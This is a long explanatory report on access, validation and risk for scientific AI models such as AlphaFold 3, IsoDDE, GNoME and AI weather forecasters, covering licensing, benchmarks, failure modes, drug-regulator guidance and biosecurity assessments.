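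DeepMind published a safety assessment on the day it launched AlphaFold 3. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) describe an internal ethics and safety review and consultations with more than 50 experts in fields from virology to national security. They compared AlphaFold 3 with other AI tools and with the Protein Data Bank, which already contains structures from viruses and other pathogens. They concluded that it "can be safely released" and that it did not materially increase risk compared with structure predictors that were already available. Whether AlphaFold counts as a design tool is disputed. They said firmly that it does not, but accepted that it had helped others build such tools.

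Griffin and colleagues assessed only that day's release, a web server, and did not say whether publishing the weights would be equally safe. Still, if a model adds little to the risk from tools that anyone can already download, it is hard to see why its own weights would be dangerous. Six months later, DeepMind gave those weights to academics.

The server had one biosecurity measure, a block on a small number of viral protein sequences. DeepMind introduced it as a trial of how companies might screen requests to more powerful models in future, and did not claim that AlphaFold 3 needed it. A filter of this kind works only on the server, so it would not affect a copy that someone runs at a university.

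DeepMind had cited safety when it withheld parts of an earlier model, AlphaMissense, which predicts which changes to a protein are harmful. It published the code in 2023 but kept back parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses. Johnson argues that a company worried about the safety of AlphaFold 3 could have done the same. Researchers could then have inspected the method, but anyone who wanted a working copy would have had to train it from scratch.

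All this suggests that the restriction was commercial, although other people partly explained it as a safety measure. The distinction matters to a regulator because the owner will tighten or drop a commercial restriction for commercial reasons, even though it may also keep out some people who would misuse the tool. Such a restriction also sorts users by the wrong criteria for safety. For example, the terms that followed in November 2024 excluded a vaccine company but admitted any university laboratory that Google approved.

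### Weights on request

DeepMind and Isomorphic kept their promise with a few days to spare. On 11 November 2024, Isomorphic Labs announced that they had released the code and weights for academic use. Anyone could download the code. A person who wanted the weights had to fill in a form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, which sets out these conditions:

- Only non-commercial organisations and people working for them may use the weights or the predictions. These include universities, non-profit institutes, government bodies and news organisations.
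- Nobody may use the weights or predictions for commercial activities, including research that a university does on behalf of a company.
- Nobody may use the predictions to train a similar structure predictor.
- Users may not pass the weights to anyone outside their organisation. They may publish and adapt predictions, but must tell readers that Google's terms still apply to them.
- Google decides each request at its sole discretion and aims to answer within two or three working days.

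Each copy of the weights contains an identifier that links it to the person who requested it, so Google could trace a copy that appeared on a public website. Google also keeps records of downloads so that it can investigate breaches. HKU's *AlphaFold 3* tells researchers at the University of Hong Kong that each of them must request and download a personal copy.

Headlines such as VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind open sources AlphaFold 3* were therefore only partly right. The code was free to download, but it is useless without the weights, and its original licence also ruled out commercial use. DeepMind has since relaxed the licence. Its code repository, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, now lists Apache 2.0, although the request form still names the old licence. A company may now use the code but must supply its own weights, and the repository includes software for running the model but not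 for training it.

The release addressed much of the letter's complaint. Academics could now run AlphaFold 3 in bulk, try it on new molecules, and look for the kinds of cases where it fails. Researchers in drug companies, who had the most use for predictions about drugs, still could not check it on their own projects. And because Google can refuse anyone, academics cannot count on access to the next version.

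### How long the restriction lasted

By then other groups had made good progress on replacements for AlphaFold 3. In June 2024, Callaway (2024) had already reported in *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?* that researchers wanted to build fully accessible versions. AlQuraishi's group was working from the pseudocode.

The start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model, Chai-1, in September 2024, four months after the *Nature* paper. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed in November with Boltz-1, which companies could use and retrain freely. AlQuraishi and his partners released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025.

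Some of these models were initially weaker than AlphaFold 3, but by February 2026 similar models had come close to fully matching it, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, first published in *Nature*. Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*, lists Boltz-2, Chai-1, OpenFold3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom as roughly matching or rivalling AlphaFold 3 on standard tests of how proteins bind small molecules. Some models could also do more than AlphaFold 3. For example, Boltz-2, released in 2025, predicts how strongly a potential drug binds to its target, which chemists otherwise estimate with slow physics calculations.

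A company without access to AlphaFold 3 had to wait four to six months for a usable substitute, and perhaps a year or so longer for one about as good. The restriction on academics ended around when the first substitutes arrived.

Restrictions on other models may not fail this quickly. AlphaFold 3's developers had published a detailed description of their method, and all the scientific data they trained it on was public. The groups that copied it also had the money and computers to train such a model. A model is harder to copy if its developer keeps the method secret or trains it on data nobody else has.

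### IsoDDE

Isomorphic has done the first and may be doing the second. On 10 February 2026 it announced the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), a set of models that predict how proteins and potential drugs fit together, how strongly they bind, and where on a protein a drug might attach. The company reports that IsoDDE is far more accurate than AlphaFold 3 on difficult cases. Isomorphic Labs (2026) offered "a glimpse at a subset" of the system's abilities and said that its own drug designers use them every day.

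IsoDDE has no public server, released code or form for requesting weights. Isomorphic published a 27-page technical report that describes results but gives little detail on how the company got them. Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, said the models are "profoundly different" from other efforts, and the company has no plans to explain how. AlQuraishi called IsoDDE a major advance and added that "we know nothing of the details".

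Outsiders can benefit from IsoDDE in two ways, both with Isomorphic's agreement. The first is through a partnership. Isomorphic has drug-development deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis, and has made separate versions of the system for work with partners. The second is through a unit that will use IsoDDE to design treatments and other countermeasures for governments and non-profit organisations during new outbreaks. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs' *Our approach to bioresilience* (July 2026) describes this unit running IsoDDE on others' behalf, whereas it says DeepMind is giving trusted researchers access to its latest AI systems for work on vaccines. A health ministry might therefore get a drug candidate from IsoDDE without being able to examine the model.

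Johnson, a critic of AlphaFold 3, had suggested that DeepMind put out a preprint or a blog post until it released everything needed to reproduce the results. Isomorphic did something close to that with IsoDDE in 2026. It did not claim the authority of peer review this time, so nobody can accuse it of misusing a journal. But scientists also lost their means of applying pressure, since in 2024 they could appeal to an editor and to the journal's written policy. The public learned less about IsoDDE than it had about AlphaFold 3.

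Secrecy also makes oversight harder. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington security organisation, Teran (2026) notes that keeping a model private may prevent some misuse but leaves people outside the company less able to see what the most advanced models can do. A regulator who knows only the public models may be a generation behind the most advanced ones.

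It is uncertain how long Isomorphic can stay ahead. Gabriele Corso, one of Boltz-2's developers, says his team's progress suggests that models can still improve a lot with public data, and he described IsoDDE as "a new baseline to match". Competitors can learn what is possible even from a report that doesn't disclose the method. But in May 2026, three months after the announcement, Buntz still placed the open models a generation behind.

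### Does public data give the public a claim?

AlphaFold's critics often point out that the public paid for much of its training data. The factual part of this argument is strong. Abramson and colleagues state that all the scientific datasets used to train and evaluate AlphaFold 3 are freely available from public sources. The most important is the Protein Data Bank. Its American operator has estimated that determining a structure again would cost about $100,000 on average. At that price, replacing the archive's roughly 200,000 structures would cost about $20 billion. This figure gives an idea of how much work DeepMind could use for free, though it doesn't measure what taxpayers spent, since companies deposit structures too and costs have changed over 50 years.

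The public doesn't necessarily have a legal right to the result, because Google DeepMind used the data as the licences allow. The archive's operators have given up all copyright restrictions on the data and expressly allow commercial use, as DeepMind notes in its repository. UniProt, the main database of protein sequences, asks only for credit.

Some people argue that the public has a moral claim, because taxpayers should not pay for the data and then pay again, through high drug prices, for what a company learned from it. Opponents can answer that DeepMind's use of the archive took nothing from anyone, since every structure is still there and any laboratory could have built AlphaFold from the same files. Governments make data free partly so that companies will turn it into products, and a drug company might avoid an archive that obliged it to publish whatever it made.

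The second argument seems stronger for AlphaFold 3. DeepMind restricted access to the model, but the makers of Chai-1 and Boltz-1 could build similar ones because they had the same public data. The public could therefore get an alternative without a right to AlphaFold 3, as long as no one could restrict access to the data archive.

Google forbids users of AlphaFold 3 to train similar models on its predictions, even though DeepMind improved AlphaFold 2 by training it on an earlier version's predictions. As a result, a system built from shared data adds less to that data than it could. A rule aimed at this condition would be much narrower than a general public right to the model, and easier to defend.

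Public data offers this protection only while it is good enough to build competitive models, and that may be changing. Drug companies have large private collections of structures showing how their candidate drugs bind to proteins. Michael Schaarschmidt, Isomorphic's director of machine learning, says the company uses public data, artificially generated data and data that it tries to license from others. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, pointed out that Isomorphic had made extensive efforts to obtain companies' private structures, so nobody outside can tell how much of IsoDDE's performance comes from them. Corso doubts that those structures were essential, but Teran expects private data to widen the gap between open and closed models and to concentrate the best abilities in a few rich companies.

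Developers of open models also use private data. Boltz, now a company that Corso leads, has agreed to train models on Pfizer's data. One reason AlQuraishi gave for rebuilding AlphaFold 3 was that a drug company can train an open model on its own structures without handing them to a competitor. The best-trained version of a public method can therefore remain private.

The OpenFold consortium, the group behind OpenFold3, by contrast released all its training data. This is more useful than releasing weights alone because another group can repeat the training, remove part of the data to see what it contributed, or correct an error and retrain. Teran does not think the release is typical of where the field is going. The release also cannot make up for the structures that drug companies have never deposited.

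Governments could put conditions on data they pay for in future, though they may not use those conditions to keep the data open. Teran cites a November 2025 US executive order, meant to advance American work on AI and biology, which requires "uniform and stringent" controls on outside collaborators' access to data. She takes the order as a sign that even government-sponsored work may not be public.

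The Cali Fund asks companies to contribute money instead of access. Members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity launched it in February 2025 to share the benefits of genetic sequence data, much of which comes from plants, animals and microbes in poorer countries. Under its rules, large companies in industries that benefit from such data, including pharmaceuticals, should pay about 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue. At least half the money should support Indigenous peoples and local communities.

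The idea fits AlphaFold reasonably well, because the system depends on sequences as much as on structures. Its searches cover MGnify, a collection of sequences from microbes in soil, seawater and other environments. But companies do not have to pay unless a country's law requires it, and the United States has never joined the convention. A drug developer with nothing yet on sale may have no profit to share. A company that pays in full still has no duty to let anyone use its model. The fund could compensate people for the use of sequences from their countries, but it would not have changed any of the four decisions about access.

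### The company's case

Isomorphic's defenders can say that the public will get its return in medicines. DeepMind spent years on research before AlphaFold 2 was ready, and developing a drug costs far more than training a model. A drug candidate still has to go through laboratory work and clinical trials, where it may fail. Investors who fund this work want a reason to think that Isomorphic will find drugs its competitors won't.

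Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, which Buntz says brought its outside funding to about $2.6 billion. On 17 November it announced another $5 billion in a round led by the investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, its second multibillion-dollar round in six months (Taylor, 2026). This brought the total to about $7.6 billion, including money from Alphabet. The company says it will spend the new money on improving IsoDDE, researching how diseases work, and taking its drug candidates into clinical trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

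The public has not yet received the promised benefit. In May, Isomorphic had 17 drug programmes but had not given a drug to any patient. Demis Hassabis, who runs both Isomorphic and DeepMind, had moved the target for its first clinical trial from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. In November the company reported good preclinical results, from the stage before tests in people, and said it was still preparing for trials. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes about the industry, warned when AlphaFold 3 came out that chemists cannot tell from a better structure whether a drug will be toxic or survive passing through the liver. IsoDDE covers more of the drug design process than AlphaFold 3 did, but Isomorphic has not yet shown that the system can avoid such failures.

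Even if the drugs arrive, the model may not need to be secret. Drug companies usually protect a medicine by patenting the molecule, and the patent is just as valid if everyone knows which software helped find the molecule. Secrecy helps earlier, when several companies are looking for a molecule against the same target and the one with the best predictions may find it first. Kohli's remark about protecting Isomorphic's drug discovery makes sense given that advantage.

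The funding rounds don't show how much the advantage is worth. Isomorphic raised most of its money after academics had AlphaFold 3 and companies had free substitutes for it, so releasing that model did not ruin the business. But by then investors were buying shares in a company that had IsoDDE, which nobody else had. This history is consistent with a compromise in which a company keeps its newest system to itself and releases the previous one once competitors have largely caught up and secrecy is worth little. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic came close to this with AlphaFold 3, though they have not promised to do it again.

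The British government is in a position to ask Isomorphic for access to its models. The UK Sovereign AI Fund, which invests public money in AI companies, invested in Isomorphic in May and again in November. Isomorphic's November announcement does not give the size of the fund's stake or mention any access for British researchers in return. As a shareholder, the public would gain if the company's drugs succeed. An investor can also negotiate terms before it pays, including a date by which an older model becomes available to universities and hospitals. That would be simpler than claiming a right to the model afterwards because its training data was public.

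## Who checks that the predictions are right?

A biologist can't tell by looking at a predicted protein structure whether it is right, because AlphaFold returns a full set of coordinates even when the shape is wrong. The surest check is the slow experiment that the prediction was meant to replace, so most users depend on somebody else having tested the system. Governance includes deciding who does the testing, who pays for it and whether a developer can avoid it, even when nobody means any harm.

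Errors can also spread when other researchers build on the predictions. Laboratories have established procedures for judging the accuracy of an experimental structure, while a predicted one comes at best with an estimate of its accuracy, as the US grant abstract *Prospective analysis to determine model accuracy performance and boundaries* points out. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that a collaboration including Google DeepMind has added almost two million predicted complexes to the AlphaFold Database. In drug discovery, a modelling error can misdirect a project and waste a lot of time and money, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*.

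### CASP as an inspector

Structure prediction has an unusually good independent check in CASP, the contest that made AlphaFold famous in 2020. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded it, according to UC Davis Genome Center's *CASP and the Nobel Prize-Winning Breakthrough of AlphaFold*. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* explains that the organisers find targets by asking laboratories for structures they are about to solve or have not yet made public. Assessors may not compete in the part of the contest they judge, and entrants may not contact them.

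Entrants submit predictions, not software, though they must describe their methods in an abstract if they want the assessors' recognition or a talk at the conference. A blind test can therefore check a closed model, as it did for AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered months before releasing the code. Moult thinks this kind of test was part of what attracted DeepMind. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, he says the company picked a problem where it could show "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded.

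Five scientists at American, Swiss and German institutions organise the CASP contest. John Jumper and David Baker sit on its advisory board, so CASP isn't entirely separate from the people whose work it tests, although others do the judging. The US National Institute of General Medical Sciences supported the 2024 round (Kryshtafovych and Moult, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*). NIH RePORTER's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* lists a grant of $638,990 for a project that ended in May 2025. That August, *Science* reported that the contest was close to shutting down for lack of money. The 2026 round went ahead, but it is odd that the main independent check on a field attracting billions of dollars depends on such a small grant.

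More than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models in 2024, and the results suggested that progress had levelled off. For 2026, the organisers concentrated on what deep learning still does badly, including antibodies bound to their targets, drug-like molecules, RNA, and proteins that take several shapes. The conference opened in Rome on 30 November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places with a system that runs multiple prediction engines and selects among their results. Their information came from the supercomputer centre, so this is the winners' own account.

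### Reading a confidence score

CASP measures how well a system does across a set of targets. AlphaFold also provides its own error estimates to help users decide whether to trust a particular prediction.

The first is the score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid, called pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test). The network learned in training to estimate how well the distances around each amino acid would match those in the experimental structure. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) gives the usual interpretation: a score above 70 means the protein's backbone is probably right, though side chains may be out of place, and a score above 90 means the prediction is very likely to agree closely with experiment.

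The second score is predicted aligned error, which applies to pairs of amino acids. It estimates, in ångströms, how far one amino acid would be from its true position if the predicted and true structures were aligned at the other. DonanımHaber's *Yeni nesil ilaçların önünü açacak yapay zekâ* reports that rival models, including Geodesic Intelligence's NovaAtom-Lite, supply the same two scores.

Suppose AlphaFold predicts the structure of a protein with 320 amino acids. The first 150 have a pLDDT of about 93, the next 25 about 40, and the last 145 about 91. The predicted aligned error is about 2 ångströms for pairs of amino acids within either long stretch, but about 25 for pairs with one in each. The user sees two compact lumps side by side on the screen, joined by a loop.

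The scores support the shape of each lump, so a chemist could reasonably study a pocket in either one. The loop may have no fixed shape, or it may have one that AlphaFold failed to predict. The position of one lump relative to the other is little better than a guess, so a pocket between them might not exist. A chemist who checked only pLDDT would see high scores for 92% of the protein and could miss the uncertainty about how the lumps are positioned.

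A score of 80 also doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) converts AlphaFold's scores for the contact between molecules into probabilities. Its method, isotonic calibration, compares scores with known outcomes and fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. Users can then read off the chance that a prediction meets a chosen quality standard.

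Scores from different models aren't comparable either. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports the cut-off score that best separated right from wrong predictions of how small molecules bind. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cut-off was 0.92 for AlphaFold 3, 0.99 for Protenix, a similar model, and 0.75 for Chai-1. A laboratory that switched models but kept its old cut-off would accept bad predictions or throw away good ones.

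### Where structure predictors fail

AlphaFold 3 can predict false structure in disordered regions, the parts of a protein that have no stable shape. To address this, DeepMind added predictions from an earlier model, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) explains that the earlier model shows disordered regions as long, loose loops, which users can recognise.

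In *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, Gopalan and Narayanan (2025) ran AlphaFold 3 on 72 mostly disordered proteins and compared the results with a database of experimental findings. They counted 22% of the amino acids as hallucinations. Another 10% disagreed with the database but might become ordered under some conditions, for example when the protein binds a partner. The study is small, and the 22% probably overstates the danger because it includes ordered regions to which AlphaFold gave a low confidence score. A low score warns the user, so these errors are much less dangerous than a high score for a shape that doesn't exist.

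Drug developers have more reason to worry about molecules unlike those in the training data. Škrinjar and colleagues built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses from 2,600 structures of proteins with small molecules bound to them. All became public after 30 September 2021, the training cut-off for the four models they tested, including AlphaFold 3. For each structure, they found the most similar one in the training data, comparing the protein's pocket and the way the molecule sat in it. All four models did worse as similarity fell. The models usually found the right pocket but positioned the molecule incorrectly within it.

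Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise. They found that for familiar cases, the crude method of copying the molecule's position from the most similar known structure did almost as well as AlphaFold 3, which supports their conclusion well. More data of the same kind may not help much, since Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more archive entries than its predecessor but was no better on unfamiliar cases.

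The finding also changes how to read earlier test results. AlphaFold 3 places about 81% of molecules correctly on PoseBusters, a widely used benchmark. But 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters are fairly similar to something in the training data, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model would handle a new type of drug.

*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* provides some evidence on the other side. It tested predictions for molecules bound to Mac1, a coronavirus enzyme. AlphaFold 3 put 92% of 489 molecules in the right area, compared with 80% for a conventional program, even though the conventional program started from the enzyme's known structure and AlphaFold 3 had only the sequence. The models could also reproduce the positions of molecules unlike those they had trained on. This is encouraging for chemists working on a well-studied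 protein, but it is weaker evidence about new proteins. The models had also not struggled to find the right area in Runs N' Poses.

The results of a blind challenge on another coronavirus protein, the main protease, were similarly ambiguous. *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* reports that several entries based on AlphaFold 3 and similar models got more than 80% of cases right. A simple method that fitted each molecule to known relatives got about 70% right.

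Masters and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on proteins altered so that they should no longer bind their usual molecule. They began with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the cell's energy carrier. In one version they replaced every amino acid lining the binding pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed nearly everything that holds ATP in place. In another they used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket. The models still placed ATP in or near the pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

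They then repeated the test with AlphaFold 3 on a set of 285 complexes. More than half of the molecules it had originally placed correctly stayed where they were after the pocket had been destroyed. The confidence score did not give enough warning either, since between 42% and 52% of predictions scoring above 80 still had the molecule in its original position. Masters and colleagues take this as a sign that the models recognise a familiar protein instead of calculating the forces between atoms.

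Simple software can catch some of these faults. Škrinjar and colleagues found that 23.4% of predictions put atoms of the protein and the small molecule too close together, and 16% had a molecule with the wrong handedness. Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1 that applies physical rules while it builds the structure, fixes most of these errors, but it does no better on unfamiliar molecules. Its wrong answers are physically possible, which makes them harder to spot.

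### Checking a closed model

Isomorphic Labs says that IsoDDE, its unreleased successor to AlphaFold 3, has made large gains on this problem. The figures below come from the company's own report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), as reported in *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*.

| Test | Measure | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
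| Small molecules least like the training data (Runs N' Poses) | Correct predictions | 50% | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| 334 new antibody complexes | Highly accurate predictions | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
| Strength of binding, FEP+ 4 set | Correlation with measurements | 0.85 | FEP+, a physics-based method: 0.78 |
| Strength of binding, OpenFE set | Correlation with measurements | 0.73 | FEP+: 0.72 |

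The first and most important result rests on few cases. When *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) ran four models on the same category, all four produced predictions for only 83 complexes, containing 90 small molecules. With 90 cases, chance could move a score of 50% by about ten percentage points in either direction. The reported gap is much larger, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the advantage over FEP+ on the OpenFE set is negligible.

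Outsiders can check the AlphaFold 3 score that IsoDDE is supposed to have beaten, because the benchmark is public and academics can get AlphaFold 3's weights. But they can't run IsoDDE on the same cases or on molecules of their own, or look for the kinds of protein on which it fails.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the hardest cases were hard for IsoDDE. Škrinjar and colleagues measured similarity against public structures. If Isomorphic also trained on drug companies' private structures, a molecule that looks unfamiliar may closely resemble one in data that outsiders can't see. Inc. Russia reports that private data improved another model, OpenFold3. After five drug companies helped fine-tune it on 20,167 confidential structures, the share of highly accurate predictions on a test set rose from about a third to more than half. Outsiders can't freely test the fine-tuned model either.

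According to Scientific American, Isomorphic's versions for its partners differ from the one in the report, so even a perfect check of the published figures would not cover them.

An open model is much easier to examine. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) released an antibody benchmark with its model, OpenDDE, and *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* has already used the benchmark to compare other systems. Critics can also check OpenFold3's public training data for overlap with a test.

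Isomorphic could answer most of these doubts without revealing its method. It could enter the next CASP, as DeepMind did in 2020, or let an independent laboratory send it sequences and molecules whose structures are still secret. A regulator or a large customer could reasonably ask for either test before relying on the company's numbers.

### Predicted crystals

Materials science had no contest like CASP when Google DeepMind announced its largest result in the field. GNoME, a system that predicts which crystals are stable, produced 2.2 million candidates. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) lists about 380,000 of them as the most stable. "Stable" here means that a quantum-mechanical calculation predicts the crystal would not break down into other known materials. Experimenters had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

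Two materials chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, reviewed part of the list and published their objections in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Many of the listed compounds were minor variations on known materials, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They also objected to calling a compound a "material" when it had no demonstrated use. DeepMind stood by its paper.

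The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. GNoME can be good at calculating stability even if most of its crystals are useless, and a few of its 380,000 candidates could be valuable. But a stability calculation does not establish whether anyone can make a crystal or what it would be good for. DeepMind's publicity compared the result to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge, which encouraged people to assume that the crystals could be made and would be useful.

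In 2023, the makers of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had produced 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and argued in 2024 that it had made no new materials. They thought that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the laboratory had probably made a known compound in which two elements share the same positions at random. The prediction software had treated an ordered version of the same compound as a different material. The experiment did not reveal this error because software also interpreted the results.

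In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported using a generative model called MatterGen to design a crystal with a chosen stiffness, which they then had made and tested. Its stiffness was 169 gigapascals, reasonably close to the target of 200. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the compound had been known since 1972 and was in the model's training data. In December 2025, DeepMind announced that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain. More experiments should help check predictions, provided somebody outside the company can inspect the measurements.

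### Weather forecasts

Weather models have the best checking system of any science discussed here, because the actual weather is observed within days, independently of the developer. Forecasting centres compare each forecast with measurements from weather stations, balloons and satellites, and with a reconstruction of the state of the whole atmosphere. A common score is the root mean square error. The centre squares the error at each place, averages the squares and takes the square root, so one large error counts for more than several small ones. For probability forecasts, it also checks whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

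AI models do very well by such measures. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues reported in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023) that GraphCast beat the leading physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length. The physics-based model belonged to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that supplies forecasts to national weather services.

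ECMWF responded by building an AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). It made the first version operational in February 2025 and in July added a version that produces many possible forecasts. It runs AIFS alongside the physics-based model and publishes forecasts from both, so a forecaster can see when they differ. AIFS also depends on the older system, which combines millions of observations into the estimate of the atmosphere's current state from which each AI forecast starts. This arrangement suits a public body well because ECMWF can benefit from the new method without relying on it alone for a country's storm warnings.

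The need for caution is clearest with record-breaking weather. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) examined heat, cold and wind that exceeded anything in the AI models' training data for that location. ECMWF's physics-based model forecast these events more accurately than GraphCast and the other leading AI models. The AI forecasts were too cool for record heat and too warm for record cold, and their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken.

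AI weather models can fail on record-breaking weather, much as structure predictors fail on unfamiliar molecules. A good average score can hide these failures because records are rare, yet those are the days when a wrong forecast kills the most people. Checking forecasts against the weather each day will eventually reveal the error, but too late for people caught in a particular heatwave. Forecasters need to test a model separately on extremes before they rely on it for warnings.

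### What drug regulators ask for

Drug regulators don't normally check AlphaFold's predictions. They check whether a medicine works and is safe, whatever software the company used to find it. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. It covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used in drug discovery.

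The FDA proposes seven steps for producing that evidence. The company states the question, defines what the model will do, and assesses the risk. It then plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for that use. The risk depends on how much the model influences a decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a model predicts which trial participants are at low risk of a life-threatening reaction and can go home after taking a drug. If the decision is based on the model alone, and a mistake could kill someone, the company needs strong evidence.

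The European Medicines Agency (EMA) takes a similar view. Its 2024 reflection paper on AI treats drug discovery as generally low-risk for regulators, because a poor model mostly hurts the company using it. The EMA expects stricter standards if the company submits the model's results as evidence. In March 2025, the agency issued its first opinion accepting an AI method, a tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials. In January 2026, the EMA and FDA published ten non-binding shared principles, which include a clear definition of the model's use, documented data, and testing in proportion to risk.

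Leaving discovery unregulated is sensible because later tests catch many of a structure predictor's mistakes. If AlphaFold places a molecule wrongly and the molecule doesn't bind, a laboratory can find out fairly cheaply. Blind contests can also catch mistakes made by design tools. In AIntibody, a competition for AI-designed antibodies, the organisers made and tested 511 entries from 29 organisations under identical conditions, according to Aureka (2026), a company that won one of the competition's three challenges.

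Other mistakes are much more expensive to find. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* explains that most drugs that fail in trials bind well to their targets, but the target is the wrong one for the disease. No structure predictor is designed to prevent that. Only about 8% of drugs that enter human trials win approval. A trial may also miss a side effect that harms one patient in 50,000, since few trials are that large. And if an AI tool chooses the participants or measures the outcome, its errors can distort the trial that was supposed to catch them, which is why the FDA and EMA concentrate on those uses.

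If a model wrongly predicts that a good molecule won't bind, the company doesn't make it, so no laboratory or clinical test will reveal the error or what patients lost. A company could estimate how often this happens by testing a random sample of the molecules its model rejects, but neither agency asks for that in its guidance.

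## How dangerous are biological AI tools, and how can that be tested?

A model that predicts which mutations would let a virus escape immunity can help a developer choose a vaccine that will keep working. The same predictions could help someone choose mutations for a more dangerous virus.

It is hard to say how much danger biological AI tools add. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review by Aidan Peppin of the AI company Cohere and colleagues, found no known case of anyone using one to cause real-world harm. The evidence is mostly computer experiments and expert judgment.

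### A drug-discovery system in reverse

The best-known evidence is a 2022 chemistry experiment in which software rediscovered known nerve agents. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, took drug-discovery software that normally avoids molecules likely to be toxic and made it favour toxicity instead. Within six hours, it had generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be potent chemical weapons, according to Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*.

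*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) reported the result. Two of these researchers worked for the company, so the warning came partly from people who build such systems. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the work as a thought experiment that turned into a computational proof, and says it should be a "wake-up call" for the field.

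The experiment showed that people with a legitimate drug-discovery system could quickly redirect it towards harm with very small changes, but not that they could make a new weapon. The researchers did not produce the molecules, so nobody knows how many are as toxic as predicted. Some may be impossible to make or too unstable to use. Chemists raised similar doubts about GNoME's long list of predicted crystals.

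The data scientist Chris von Csefalvay raised another objection in *A different shade of grey* (2022), where he called the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough of them. His objection is relevant to measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a tool than without it. Someone able to make a nerve agent could choose one with well-documented effects, so a list of untested alternatives may add little.

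The experiment is also only indirect evidence about biology. Most concern about biological AI tools is about pathogens because a virus, unlike a poison, can spread from person to person.

### The Global Risk Index

In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, and RAND Europe published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. They wanted to find out which tools deserved closer attention.

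The researchers divided the field into eight categories:

- viral vector design (altering viruses that deliver genes or vaccines into cells)
- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- genetic modification and genome design
- pathogen property prediction
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- host–pathogen interaction prediction
- experimental design, simulation and automation

They found most tools by searching the scientific literature and added others through experts and targeted searches. Zakaria gives 1,131 tools and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives 1,107, a difference too small to affect the findings. Developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

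From this list, the researchers chose 57 leading tools for detailed assessment, seeking a mix of tasks, technical designs and abilities relevant to misuse. They rated each tool on what it could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could obtain it, then combined the ratings into one score.

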